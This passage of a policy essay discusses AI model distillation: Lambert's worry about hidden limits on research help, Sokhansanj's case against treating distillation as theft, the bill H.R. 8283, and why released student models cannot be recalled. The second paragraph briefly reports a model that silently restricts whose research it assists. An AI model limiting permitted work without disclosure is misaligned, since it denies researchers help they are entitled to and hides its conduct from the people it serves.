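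The autumn figures suggest that developers could protect their models' reasoning better than Lambert expected. They also support part of his complaint, because much of the remedy was up to the companies themselves.

Lambert worries more that one company can decide, without telling anyone, whose research its model will help. Fable's hidden limits showed him this was possible, and he concluded that open models, which people can inspect and change, are safer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also warns that if the best models speed up AI research and only their owners can use them fully, universities and open projects will fall further behind.

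Sokhansanj thinks treating distillation as theft would make this worse, because a new right over model outputs would strengthen the largest developers against everyone else. The developers of small open models, such as Olmo 3, use distillation too.

Such a right would also miss much of the threat, because it would not affect a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3. Honest university laboratories, however, would face legal worries over every dataset that contains machine-written text. Sokhansanj prefers acting against fraudulent access, which would burden honest researchers very little and makes sense whether distillation turns out to matter a great deal or only slightly.

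H.R. 8283 is closer to this approach than its title suggests. It targets foreign entities of concern that distill closed American models, so it would not affect American researchers or the distillation of open-weight models. Sokhansanj accepts sanctions as a possible tool but expects them to be better at punishing distillation than preventing it. That seems right for companies that already use resellers and false names. Sanctions might still discourage a company like Alibaba, which could lose business abroad.

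### Students already released

All these measures apply before a student model is trained. A company can ban an account, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already received. Once the distiller trains a student and publishes its parameters, anyone can copy the file, and neither the teacher's developer nor the distiller can take those copies back. A government can order a website to remove the file, but it cannot order everyone who has downloaded it, in every country, to delete it.

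A released student model can also serve as a teacher, and in some ways it is easier to distil than the closed model it learned from. Better defences around Claude or GPT will not affect anyone who distils the released student.
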